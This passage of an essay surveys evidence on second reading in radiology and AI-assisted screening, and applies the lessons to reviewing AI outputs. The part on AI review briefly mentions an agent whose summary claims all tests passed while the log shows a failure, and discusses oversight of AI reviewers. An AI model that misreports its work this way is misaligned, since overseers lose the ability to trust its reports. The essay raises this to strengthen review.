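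Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch programme with a much larger difference. It recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed, and its sensitivity was 83.1% with independent second reads and 75.5% with open ones. Second readers copying the first reader's alarms can't explain the lower sensitivity, because agreeing with an alarm doesn't cause a cancer to be missed. Dutch readers who could see that a colleague had found nothing presumably raised fewer concerns of their own, although the English readers didn't.

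Seniority affects how much reviewers copy. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 sets of mammograms from a Scottish service whose second readers could choose to reveal the first opinion. Second readers agreed with the first opinion more often when the first reader had more experience than they did. The team found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers the pair detected, but with 712 cancers across 81 pairs, they could easily have missed a link. De Vries and colleagues suggest that new readers could learn by acting as second readers who can see the first opinion. That may train them well, but a new reader who can see a senior colleague's opinion is a weak check on it.

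One advantage of an open read is that the first reader's findings show the second reader where to look. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, four radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, either alone or with the findings of a radiographer, the professional who takes the images. With the radiographer's findings, their average sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, though the weakest radiologist gained 22 points and the strongest almost none. False alarms also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Merging two separate reports afterwards might have worked just as well. A second reader can make an independent judgement and still benefit from the first reader's findings by recording that judgement before opening the first report.

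### What discussion and arbitration change

Discussion should remove false alarms, because one reader can explain to the other why a shadow is harmless. It can also remove real findings if the mistaken reader is more persuasive.

In another part of Quekel's experiment, four pairs of readers looked together at the films on which they had disagreed when reading alone. Their sensitivity rose from 28% to 37%, and their specificity fell from 93% to 92%. Independent double reading raised sensitivity more, from 33% to 46%, but lowered specificity by five points. Discussion improved performance by 14% on Quekel's combined measure, the odds ratio, compared with only 4% for independent double reading.

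The set had 30 cancers, so a nine-point gain is fewer than three extra cancers per pair, and the ranking could easily change. These pairs discussed only their disagreements, so they could not find a cancer that both had missed.

Larger datasets give mixed results. Canon and colleagues (2003), whose study Geijer and Geijer include, checked readings of 994 bowel X-rays against endoscopy, an examination with a camera. Single readers had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 91%. Joint reading left sensitivity at 76% and lowered specificity to 86%, so adding a second reader increased false alarms without improving detection.

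But *Screening mammography*, an analysis of 54,808 Danish women, gives a much better result for consensus. The two readers found cancer in 0.68% and 0.63% of the women individually, and in 0.78% by consensus. Consensus also produced no more false alarms than the more cautious reader alone. Perhaps discussion settles more disputes about mammograms than about bowel X-rays, where a faint shape may stay ambiguous.

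Arbitration has the best evidence for reducing false alarms. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) used data from 805,206 women in the English trial that Cooper and colleagues also studied. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, and the two readers together 6.19%. After arbitration, the programme recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first reader would have. It still found 627 cancers that only the second reader had noticed, about 9% of the total. These were smaller on average and more often confined to the milk ducts, so some might never have harmed the patient.

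The English count leaves out any cancer that an arbiter wrongly dismissed, because a woman who isn't recalled gets no diagnosis at that screening. The Dutch data suggest how many there could be. A third reader reviewed the disagreements retrospectively, and those decisions would have lowered the sensitivity of independent reading from 83% to 76%. The third reader might have decided differently with a real patient waiting. Still, anyone who uses arbitration should record the findings that the arbiter dismisses and check later whether any were right.

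Consensus can lose findings in the same way, though the loss was small where researchers could count it. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed 106,093 mammograms for two years. Recalling every woman either radiologist flagged would have led to 1,473 recalls, compared with 1,448 after the two discussed their disagreements. At least one of the findings they dismissed after discussion was a cancer. The second radiologists could see the first opinion, though they tried not to look, so there may have been few disagreements to discuss.

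### A second peer or a specialist

A specialist may recognise what two generalists would both misread. In Duijm and colleagues' programme, the second radiologist found 37 cancers that the first had missed. Two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists, and they found 25 of those 37.

Geijer and Geijer report that Bell and Patel (2014) found a similar pattern in 1,303 body CT scans originally read by non-specialists. Core members of the abdominal imaging team recorded major discrepancies in 4.4% of the scans they reread, compared with 2.0% for colleagues with looser ties to the team. As with the reviewers at the children's hospital, some of the difference may come from stricter rather than better checking.

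Ruling that out requires finding out who was right. Zan and colleagues (2010) compared specialist and original readings of 4,534 brain and spine scans, and Eakins and colleagues (2012) did the same for 773 children referred to a specialist hospital. In cases where the truth later became known, the specialist's reading was the more accurate one 84% of the time in Zan's study and 90% of the time in Eakins's.

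These figures don't mean that specialists are right 84% or 90% of the time. They presumably describe disagreements, since neither report can be more accurate if both say the same thing. They also cover only patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and doctors are more likely to order a biopsy or an operation if the specialist has found something. If the specialist wrongly dismisses a tumour, the mistake may go unnoticed for years or be discovered at another hospital.

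Suppose specialists and first readers disagree about 100 patients (the figures are invented). In 60 cases the specialist adds a finding, and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40 the specialist dismisses a finding, and is right 60% of the time. So the specialist is right in 78 of the 100 cases. If doctors establish the true diagnosis in 50 of the cases with an added finding but only five of those with a dismissed one, the specialist will appear to be right in 48 of 55 cases, or 87%.

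The specialists may also have had better information. A referral hospital often has later scans, a fuller history and the treating team on site, so part of their advantage could come from context. Similarly, a company that sends AI-written code to a security expert along with extra documents will find it hard to tell whether the expert's skill or the documents helped.

Specialists also miss things. Lindgren and colleagues (2014), also in Geijer and Geijer's review, had specialists reread 398 abdominal scans and attributed discrepancies of medium importance to the specialists in 2% of the scans. Eurin and colleagues (2012) had a second reader search 177 whole-body scans of injured patients without seeing the first results. This reader found 157 injuries that the first had missed, mostly minor ones, but missed injuries in 14 patients. Those injuries could have dropped out of the record if the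 second report had replaced the first, so the two lists need to be merged, whoever wrote the second one.

Geijer and Geijer conclude that it may be more efficient to have specialists do the first reading than to have everything read twice. They cite an estimate from Norway that reading a third of all examinations twice took up 20 to 25% of radiologists' working hours. Their preference for specialists rests partly on studies in which the specialist also decided what the right answer was, a weakness they acknowledge.

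### Pairing reviewers of AI work

The overlap in radiologists' mistakes is another reason to pair reviewers who differ in expertise or information. They can also differ in method.

A second software engineer checking the code change that deletes old customer records would mostly catch slips in the code. A records manager might not be able to read the code, but would ask whether the company is allowed to delete the records. Giving one of two engineers the customer contract could have the same effect. But more information doesn't always help. Quekel's readers did hardly any better at finding early lung cancer when they had the patient's history and earlier films. The extra file has to be relevant to an error that the output might contain.

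Two reviewers use different methods if one reads the code and the other runs it on test data. For a summary of a lease, one could check each sentence against the lease, while the other answers the tenant's question from the lease and then compares that answer with the summary's. The second reviewer is more likely to notice if the summary leaves out the break clause.

Pairing a radiologist with software that marks suspicious spots has had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* describes an experiment with 12 radiologists and 300 chest films. Sensitivity for lung nodules was 64% for one radiologist, 67.8% with the software and 73.1% with a second radiologist. But Rubin and colleagues (2005), cited in Geijer and Geijer's review, found that software helped more than a second radiologist on CT scans. Sensitivity was 50% for one radiologist,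 63% for two and at least 76% for one with software. A different method can beat a second person, but only if it is good at catching the kind of error in question.

The right way to combine two reviewers' judgements depends on what each reviewer knows. Majority voting works best when all the reviewers could have seen the problem. Suppose only reviewer A has the contract and flags the deletion. If reviewer B passes the change, and so does a third reviewer who votes blind and without the contract, the only person who knew about the problem is outvoted. Two generalists could outvote a security specialist in the same way. In such cases, either reviewer should be able to raise a finding, and an arbiter should see the reason for it and the file it is based on.

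The arbiter should also compare findings rather than verdicts. If one reviewer rejects the lease summary because a date is wrong and the other because the break clause is missing, they agree that it fails but have found different errors. Someone who fixes only the date will send the tenant a summary that still lacks the break clause.

### Two copies of one model

A company may also use AI systems as reviewers, and the cheapest way to get a second opinion is to run the same model twice. The second run is procedurally independent because it doesn't have access to the first run's answer. But both runs share the same training, so if the model tends to read the tenant's question as one about notice periods, it may do so both times. Similarly, a copy of the model that wrote the summary may repeat the same misreading when it checks the summary.

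Repeat readings by one person are the nearest human equivalent to running a model twice. In *Gains in accuracy from averaging ratings of abnormality* (Swensson, Gur and colleagues, 1999), six radiologists each rated 529 chest films six times. Averaging one radiologist's six ratings improved accuracy by a relative 30%. Averaging reduces chance variation, such as a moment's inattention, but can't correct a habit that affects every reading. A second run of a model should help in the same limited way.

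Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of every 100 errors. It can never detect 15 of them, and on each run it has about a 94% chance of catching each of the other 85. Two runs together catch about 85 errors, and ten runs still catch 85. If the two runs' misses were independent, they would catch 96 together. A manager who assumed this would expect four errors to get past both runs, but about 15 would.

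Capture–recapture would not reveal the problem, because its estimate leaves out errors that neither run can detect. Here it would give a total of about 85 errors, which would wrongly suggest that the two runs had found nearly all of them.

Models from different companies may have less in common, but they can still make the same mistakes because they may have learned from much of the same public text. The manager can measure the overlap with seeded errors. If the first AI reviewer misses 20 of 100 seeded errors, a second with the same catch rate and unrelated mistakes would miss about four of those 20. If the second misses 18 of them, it adds very little. The same test works for a human and an AI reviewer, or for two people.

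A second copy of the model can still be useful if it gets information that the first copy lacked, such as the customer contract.

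## Which outputs to review twice, and when

Few organisations have the resources to check everything twice, so they have to choose what to recheck. Four studies in Geijer and Geijer's review show that this choice strongly affects how often a second read finds something.

| Selection | Scans read again | Reports with an error or change |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from CT, MRI and ultrasound | 11,222 | 2.7% |
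| By type: emergency head CT | 1,081 | 0.4% |
| At the first reader's request: abdominal CT | 1,071 | 14% |
| At the first reader's request: chest CT | 1,023 | 9% |

The first row counts any report the reviewers thought should change, and the other rows count only clinically important errors or changes. A high rate means the reviewers spent their time on cases that needed it, but it doesn't show the error rate among the cases nobody chose. Only the random sample can be used to estimate how many errors there are overall.

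### Random samples and peer review

*Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) describes a programme in which experienced academic radiologists reread 200 to 300 randomly selected cases from each radiologist under review. They found significant errors in 3.5% of cases overall, but the rate for individual radiologists ranged from under 1% to over 7%.

Much of that spread could be due to chance. If every radiologist had a true error rate of 3.5%, most would still have a measured rate between 1% and 6% on a sample of 250. Samples of this size give a useful error rate when pooled across a department, but they are a poor way to rank individual radiologists.

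RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) started in 2002, is the leading system in the United States. Its users have completed 41 million reviews, according to the title of a paper by Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues, *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*. When radiologists open a patient's previous scan for comparison, they also grade the report a colleague wrote on it, using the scores for misses described earlier.

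Scoring the old report when a patient returns for a new scan is convenient, because the reviewer has to look at the old scan anyway. But the sample isn't random, since it leaves out patients who never come back for another scan. The reviewer may also have the newer scan open, which makes an old miss look more obvious than it was. Geijer and Geijer also point out that the score doesn't help the patient being reviewed.

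The samples are small too. Diagnostic Imaging describes one practice that reviews 1 to 2% of its volume and another that asks each radiologist to score about six cases a day. The article gives a rate of 1 to 4% for significant misses, so a radiologist who scores six cases a day should find one every 4 to 17 working days.

Reviewers probably record fewer than that. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that scoring leads radiologists to underreport errors and very rarely identifies a poor performer. A bad score goes on a colleague's record, and that colleague may grade the reviewer's work next month. Richard Sharpe, a radiologist at Permanente Medicine, told Radiology Today that his organisation reviews tens of thousands of studies a year and gains little from it.

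Many departments have therefore moved to peer learning, in which radiologists discuss errors as a group to improve, without grading each other. Departments that switched saw more reports of errors, which suggests people had been underreporting them. But these reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because their number depends on what colleagues choose to share.

Accreditation rules slowed the change. ACR's *Accreditations for Peer learning New Pathway* quotes a complaint from participants in a 2020 summit that ACR's own accreditation required RADPEER or a similar scoring system. ACR has since announced that it will replace RADPEER in summer 2026 with RADPEER QI, which combines routine peer review with peer learning, according to ACR's *RADPEER* page.

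A company that reviews AI outputs avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to grade a colleague's work. The problems return if the team that built the system also grades it, or if each error counts against the person who approved the output. It would be safer to have people with no stake in the result grade a random sample, and to discuss instructive failures separately.

### Choosing by type of case

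*Utility of contemporaneous dual read in the setting of emergency teleradiology reporting* compares error rates by type of scan in the double-reading exercise at Teleradiology Solutions, which changed 3.8% of reports. Rates were above average for abdominal CT and for MRI of the head or spine, and below average for CT of the head, CT of the spine and ultrasound. Scans with more images tended to have more errors, but the number of images made no clear difference once the team accounted for the type of scan.

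The company's earlier report shows how much effort selective second review can save. Jayadeepa and colleagues found clinically significant errors in 59 of 517 selected cases. Head CTs and plain X-rays made up 39.4% of the cases, or about 204, and had an error rate below 1%. Skipping them would have cut second reads by about two-fifths and missed at most two of the 59 errors. The 30% error rate for head MRI is much less certain because it is based on only about 16 cases.

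Emergency head CTs also seem to be a poor target for a second review. Specialists reread the 1,081 scans in the table and found only four significant errors, about one per 270 scans. They recorded another ten errors that did not matter.

But a type of scan with a low error rate in one place may have a high one in another. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* covers 1,250 CT scans that trainees read first and consultants read again. The discrepancy rate was 16% for brain CT and 17% for abdominal CT. The rate for the emergency head CTs was 1.3%, counting both large and small errors. The trainees' inexperience probably explains part of the difference. The mix of patients may also explain some of it, because an emergency department scans many people who have bumped their heads but have normal brains.

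The time of day seems to matter less than the type of scan. In the databank of nearly six million examinations, Pearson reports major discrepancies in 0.23% of advanced scans read overnight, 0.20% in the evening and 0.15% by day. For common scans, the rates were 0.14% overnight and 0.13% by day. So a second reader who picked advanced scans from the night shift would find about 50% more errors than one who picked the same number from the day shift. All these rates are too low because they come from voluntary complaints.

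The same databank gives mixed support for rechecking scans that fall outside the first reader's specialty. In *Subspecialty-Specific Analysis of Discrepancy Rates of Examinations Outside of Radiologists' Fellowship Training* (Roth, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), readers with matching training had about half as many major discrepancies as other readers on common scans of the brain and nerves, but 79% more on advanced scans of the abdomen.

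Roth and colleagues did not expect this and could not explain it. The company may have sent the hardest abdominal scans to its abdominal specialists. If so, the comparison has the same flaw as the one between short and detailed histories.

Someone who reviews AI work should measure the error rate for each type of output they review before they stop checking any of them. Code changes that touch customer records may well need more review than changes to the wording of a web page. But a model that is reliable on short leases in one country could be much worse on leases from another, and an old ranking of which outputs most need review would not show that.

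### Letting the first reader ask

In 2012, Norwegian radiologists asked a colleague to check 39% of CT scans and 47% of MRI scans before finalising the report, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* (2016).

The abdominal CTs in the table come from *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT* (Lauritzen, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), which compared preliminary and final reports at five hospitals and had experienced surgeons rate the changes. Of the 146 clinically important changes, three required immediate action, 35 implied a different treatment and 108 called for further investigations. Lauritzen told AuntMinnieEurope that the changes in the last group typically reflect differences in judgement, so the 14% is not a rate of clear errors.

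The 14% rate also doesn't apply to all abdominal CTs, because the first readers chose which scans to have checked and probably chose the difficult ones. Suppose they sent 39% of scans for a second read, the national figure, and 14% of those reports needed an important change. If 3% of the other reports also needed one, the overall rate would be 7.3%, about half of what the study seems to show. A quarter of the reports that needed an important change would not have had a second read.

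Nobody knows whether 3% is right, because the study covered only scans that readers had sent for checking. A department could find out by also checking a random sample of the scans that readers hadn't sent.

This method's main weakness is that people don't ask for help with mistakes they are unaware of. If the Saturday reader in Schaffer's example never saw the nodule, the scan would have looked straightforward. Overlooked findings account for 60 to 80% of radiological errors, according to research that Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) cite in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. A reader who lacks the spring scan may be just as confident, because nothing in the new images shows that an earlier one exists.

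When a radiologist requests a review, the second reader can still catch some overlooked findings by luck. The radiologist may ask a colleague about a doubtful shadow on the liver, and the colleague may notice something else. In Norway, 81% of the important changes made the findings more severe, as one would expect if second readers often added findings.

An AI system that flags outputs for review when its confidence is low has the same weakness. The chatbot that misread the tenant's question as one about notice periods could have had high confidence in its answer, and so would not have flagged it.

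### Letting an AI choose

A separate AI can flag cases that the first reader was confident about. The best evidence comes from breast screening, because many countries have two radiologists read every mammogram and would like to use fewer radiologists.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

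Its final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | Standard double reading | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). There were 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the standard arm, a difference that could be chance. The true rate with AI support could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than with standard double reading. The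 researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% higher as no worse, so the AI arm narrowly passed.

Radiologists did 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This implies only about one examination in eight still got two readers.

The rise in sensitivity, meaning the share of all screening-detected and interval cancers that screening found, is less impressive than it looks. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The rest of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening or never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

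MASAI also can't show that the AI chose the right examinations for a second reader. The radiologists saw the AI's marks as well, and the marks alone could have produced the extra detections. The trial supports using the triage and the marks together, so a company that copied only the triage could get a worse result.

In Norwegian data, only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top risk score at screening, so the Swedish rule would have sent more than half to a single reader. Some of those tumours may not have been visible yet. A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. An AI that flags errors can likewise get better at flagging errors that reviewers already catch without getting better at flagging the ones they miss, so a company should test it on both.

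Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI to add a reader instead of removing one. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had passed it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading.

A much larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, with £10 million in funding from the National Institute for Health and Care Research. At least one radiologist will still read every image, according to the Xinhua news agency report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026).

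### When the AI and the report disagree

AI can also check finished reports. Topff and colleagues tested software that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays, extracts the findings from the radiologist's report, and flags the case if the report leaves something out. It flagged 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays (21.1%) from two Dutch hospitals. An outside radiologist reviewed the flagged cases and thought 47 contained an important missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of them, including 25 lung nodules.

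That is about 150 flags for each confirmed miss, but the outside radiologist dismissed most of them at a glance and needed only about three seconds per case, or less than nine minutes for each confirmed miss. Three seconds may be too short to catch everything, though, and nobody reread the dismissed cases.

Nobody reread the 19,815 unflagged X-rays either. Rereading a random sample of 500 would have been a small start. Even if that sample had contained no missed findings, up to about 0.6% of the unflagged X-rays, or roughly 120, could still have contained one. That is more than three times as many as the system found.

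Missing context caused problems here too. The outside radiologist had no access to earlier scans, and the hospitals rejected three of the 47 findings because they were already known and had not changed. The system also could not catch a report that mentioned a nodule but wrongly called it harmless, because the nodule would appear in both the report and the AI's output. Oxipit, which makes the software, employed the outside radiologist and one of the paper's co-authors.

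Checking for a narrower range of errors produces far fewer false alarms. Topff and colleagues describe a programme by Cavallo and colleagues that checked emergency CT scans only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists corrected the reports for 34 of those 50.

For AI outputs, the equivalent is a second system that checks for one thing, such as whether an agent wrote in its summary that all tests passed when the log contains a failure. A system told to look for problems in general would probably flag far more outputs.

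### Before release or the next day

A second read has to happen before release to prevent harm, because a later one can only correct it. In Jayadeepa and colleagues' exercise, the second review came 11 to 40 minutes after the preliminary report in most cases. That is soon enough to affect many emergency decisions, though perhaps not the treatment of a stroke.

Next-day review is often too late. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees in an urban teaching hospital* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013) covers 28 cases in which a senior radiologist changed a trainee's report in a way that mattered. The revised diagnosis came after 8.6 hours on average, and 19 of the 28 patients had left the emergency department before staff there learned of it. In the British audit, 14 of 45 corrections came too late to affect the operation.

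Aaron Sodickson, a radiologist who worked with Schaffer on the malpractice research, told CRICO that some hospitals treat the final read as less urgent because somebody has already read the scan. This lower priority is one cause of delay, so having a first report may slow the discovery of mistakes in it.

Schaffer's team found cases like the Saturday-night example among real malpractice claims. Poor communication between providers was a factor more than twice as often in teleradiology claims as in other radiology claims. We can't tell from claims how often corrections get lost, because most lost corrections never lead to a claim. Sodickson also suggests that two conflicting reports make a mistake easier to see, which could increase legal risk even if double reading makes patients safer.

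Schaffer recommends that the ordering doctor know to expect a second read, and that the second radiologist contact that doctor directly about any new finding that needs action. If the doctor is off duty, the named clinician in Schaffer's other proposal would have to take the message.

Corrections are more useful when they arrive while someone is still making decisions. Robinson, Kessler and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Patient Imaging*, studied 5,834 emergency patients transferred from other hospitals to a trauma centre in Seattle. Radiologists there routinely reread the CT and MRI scans that came with the patients, and software flagged any discrepancy with the original reports. There was at least one discrepancy in 669 of 5,631 examinations (12%). Emergency doctors who compared the two reports judged that the discrepancies affected decisions in 613 of the 669 cases.

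The 92% applies only to cases with a discrepancy. It falls to 11% of all rereads, which is still a lot. The patients had just arrived and a new team was planning their care, so someone could act on the correction. But the study had no reference standard, so it can't show that the second reading was right or that patients did better. The discrepancies also lengthened the emergency stay in 544 cases.

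A company should therefore hold an AI output for review if the result would be hard to undo, such as the code change that deletes old customer records. It can send other outputs before review if it knows who will receive them and can still reach those people afterward. The tenant could get her lease summary at once, with a note that a person will check it by noon tomorrow and that she should wait until then to give notice.

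## How radiologists judge findings produced by AI

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether an AI's reading of the X-ray helped radiologists in the same experiment that showed a small gain from the clinical history. Each of the 227 radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the history, with the AI's predictions, and with both. Both the AI and the radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality.

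The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Current systems are much more capable, so the results are about how people use an AI's findings rather than how accurate AI is today. The radiologists knew that CheXpert used only the image. They had also read about its accuracy in earlier tests and looked at its output for 50 example patients.

### An accurate AI that did not help

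CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have matched the expert panel better by copying its predictions. When the radiologists could see these predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their answers did not get significantly closer to the panel's, and they took about 4% longer.

The radiologists had information that the AI lacked. When Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the AI's predictions with readings radiologists had made without it, the AUC rose to 0.88. Radiologists who combined the two in their heads did not get this improvement.

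The average combines two opposite effects. The predictions helped when the AI gave an abnormality a probability near zero, and hurt when it gave a middling probability. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the answers of those who would otherwise have been confident that nothing was there. In theory, extra information can't hurt someone who uses it properly, because they can disregard a prediction that adds nothing, so the radiologists must have been making some kind of mistake.

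### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists made two mistakes. One was automation neglect, giving the AI's finding too little weight relative to their own evidence. The correct weight for each is 1. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's finding only 0.26.

The harm arises because radiologists treat the AI's reading and their own as separate evidence when both come from the same image, an error the paper calls signal dependence neglect. Automation neglect alone can't explain the harm, because a person who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction.

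In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a lung infection. A faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 60 of these 100 patients and 180 of the other 900. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of infection at 60 in 240, or 25%. If the AI also gives 25%, based on the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing and should stay at 25%.

A radiologist who treats an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent evidence will count the same finding twice. For example, if the odds of infection are 1 to 9 before the X-ray, a shadow that is three times as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Counting the AI's report of that shadow as new evidence triples the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50%.

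With the weights from the model, the same radiologist would end up at about 34%. Automation neglect therefore reduces the error from double counting. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could make their answers worse if they still counted the evidence twice.

Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of infection at 40% and an accurate AI puts it at 25%. Both estimates are based on the same shadow, so the AI's lower figure is a reason to go below 40%. A radiologist who double counts goes higher instead, because only 10% of all patients have an infection and 25% therefore looks like further evidence of one.

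According to the model, double counting would have pushed radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of their assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction increased their average error by 0.042 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Seeing the prediction reduced the average error by 0.095 in another 25.1% of assessments and increased it by 0.032 in the remaining 52.4%. Averaged over all assessments, these effects almost cancel out.

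The same mistake is easy to make when an AI helps check another AI's work. If an engineer and an AI reviewer both approve a code change because the agent reported that all the tests passed, their two approvals are hardly better evidence than one.

### Leaving each case to the human or the AI

Since the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues worked out whether each case should go to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. They concluded that most should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. If missing an abnormality does enough harm, radiologists should decide about 51% of cases, most of them without the AI.

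This calculation treats each abnormality separately, and its main results concern cloudy areas in the lungs. In practice, a radiologist who opens an X-ray to judge the heart will see the lungs too. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that the AI found hard. A more accurate AI would presumably take a larger share of the cases. The plan also fails if the AI is confidently wrong.

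In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that chooses, case by case, whether to consult a person and what to show them. They cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which people could do better if they knew that an AI had passed a case to them but didn't see its prediction. In tests that included data on radiologists, the method did at least as well as the alternatives. But the method has to learn from records of how people responded to different ways of presenting the AI's output, which a company starting a new kind of review won't have.

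### Which radiologists gained

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on the same 227 radiologists, using 15 kinds of finding instead of the two main ones. Martin counted an answer as correct if the radiologist and the panel were on the same side of 50%. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so there were about one in 19 fewer errors with the AI. Accuracy was high in both conditions, probably because most of the 15 findings are absent in most patients, so "no" is usually right.

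Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate without it, or if they were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their accuracy. The gain was about 0.7 percentage points larger for each standard deviation of lower unaided accuracy, holding calibration equal, and about 0.5 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration, holding accuracy equal.

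Both results make sense, because a weaker reader has more errors to correct and a well-calibrated one knows better when to defer to the AI. But they are associations, so they don't show that calibration training would help. The calibration result was also no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or when the analysis covered only readings with the clinical history.

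### When the AI is wrong

Some experiments point to the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people give an AI's output too much weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

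| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. Some of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping them. The mammograms with wrong suggestions could also have been harder to read, though this is less likely when researchers choose the errors than when a real AI makes them.

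Physicians are less accurate when an AI is wrong than when it is right, but with a real AI, much of this gap can come from the difficulty of the cases rather than automation bias. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnosed chest X-rays. With the AI's diagnosis on the screen, they were right 64% of the time when the AI was right and 27% when it was wrong. Without the AI's diagnosis, physicians were right 45% and 24% of the time on the same X-rays. More than half of the gap was therefore present without any advice, because the X-rays that the AI got wrong were harder. The rest came from the help physicians got when the AI was right, and the wrong diagnoses did no measurable harm.

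Solomon and colleagues also gave physicians something to check the AI's diagnosis against, either a map of the areas that had influenced it or four confirmed examples of the same condition. Neither helped when the AI was wrong, and physicians' accuracy in those cases stayed between 25% and 27%.

The same radiologist can show both automation neglect and automation bias, giving the AI too little weight in general but still accepting a wrong suggestion about a doubtful mammogram. The form of the advice may also matter. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a finished rating they could copy, from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while those using CheXpert saw a probability and had to decide how much weight to give it.

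### What growing agreement can show

Radiologists' use of AI also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2 to 3% of the time throughout.

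Radiologists may have rejected fewer of the AI's flags because they had learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or because they had stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recognise both possibilities, and add that radiologists may have gone along with the AI for fear of being sued over a missed clot. The fall in rejections doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

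| | False alarms rejected, of 20 | Real clots rejected, of 80 | Flags rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 | 18 | 30 | 26 |
| Second year, if judgement improved | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Second year, if judgement weakened | 2 | 10 | 12 | 28 |

A manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell the two versions of the second year apart, because radiologists reject 12 flags in both. In one, they have stopped dismissing real clots and still catch 60% of the AI's false alarms. In the other, they catch only 10% of the false alarms, and two patients per 100 flagged scans are worse off than before.

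The study's other figures also don't show whether radiologists became better or worse at judging the AI's flags. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 10% of scans both before and after the AI was introduced, and death rates hardly changed. But they rejected the AI's flag on only 1.7% of scans, so their judgment could have become much better or worse without a visible effect on deaths.

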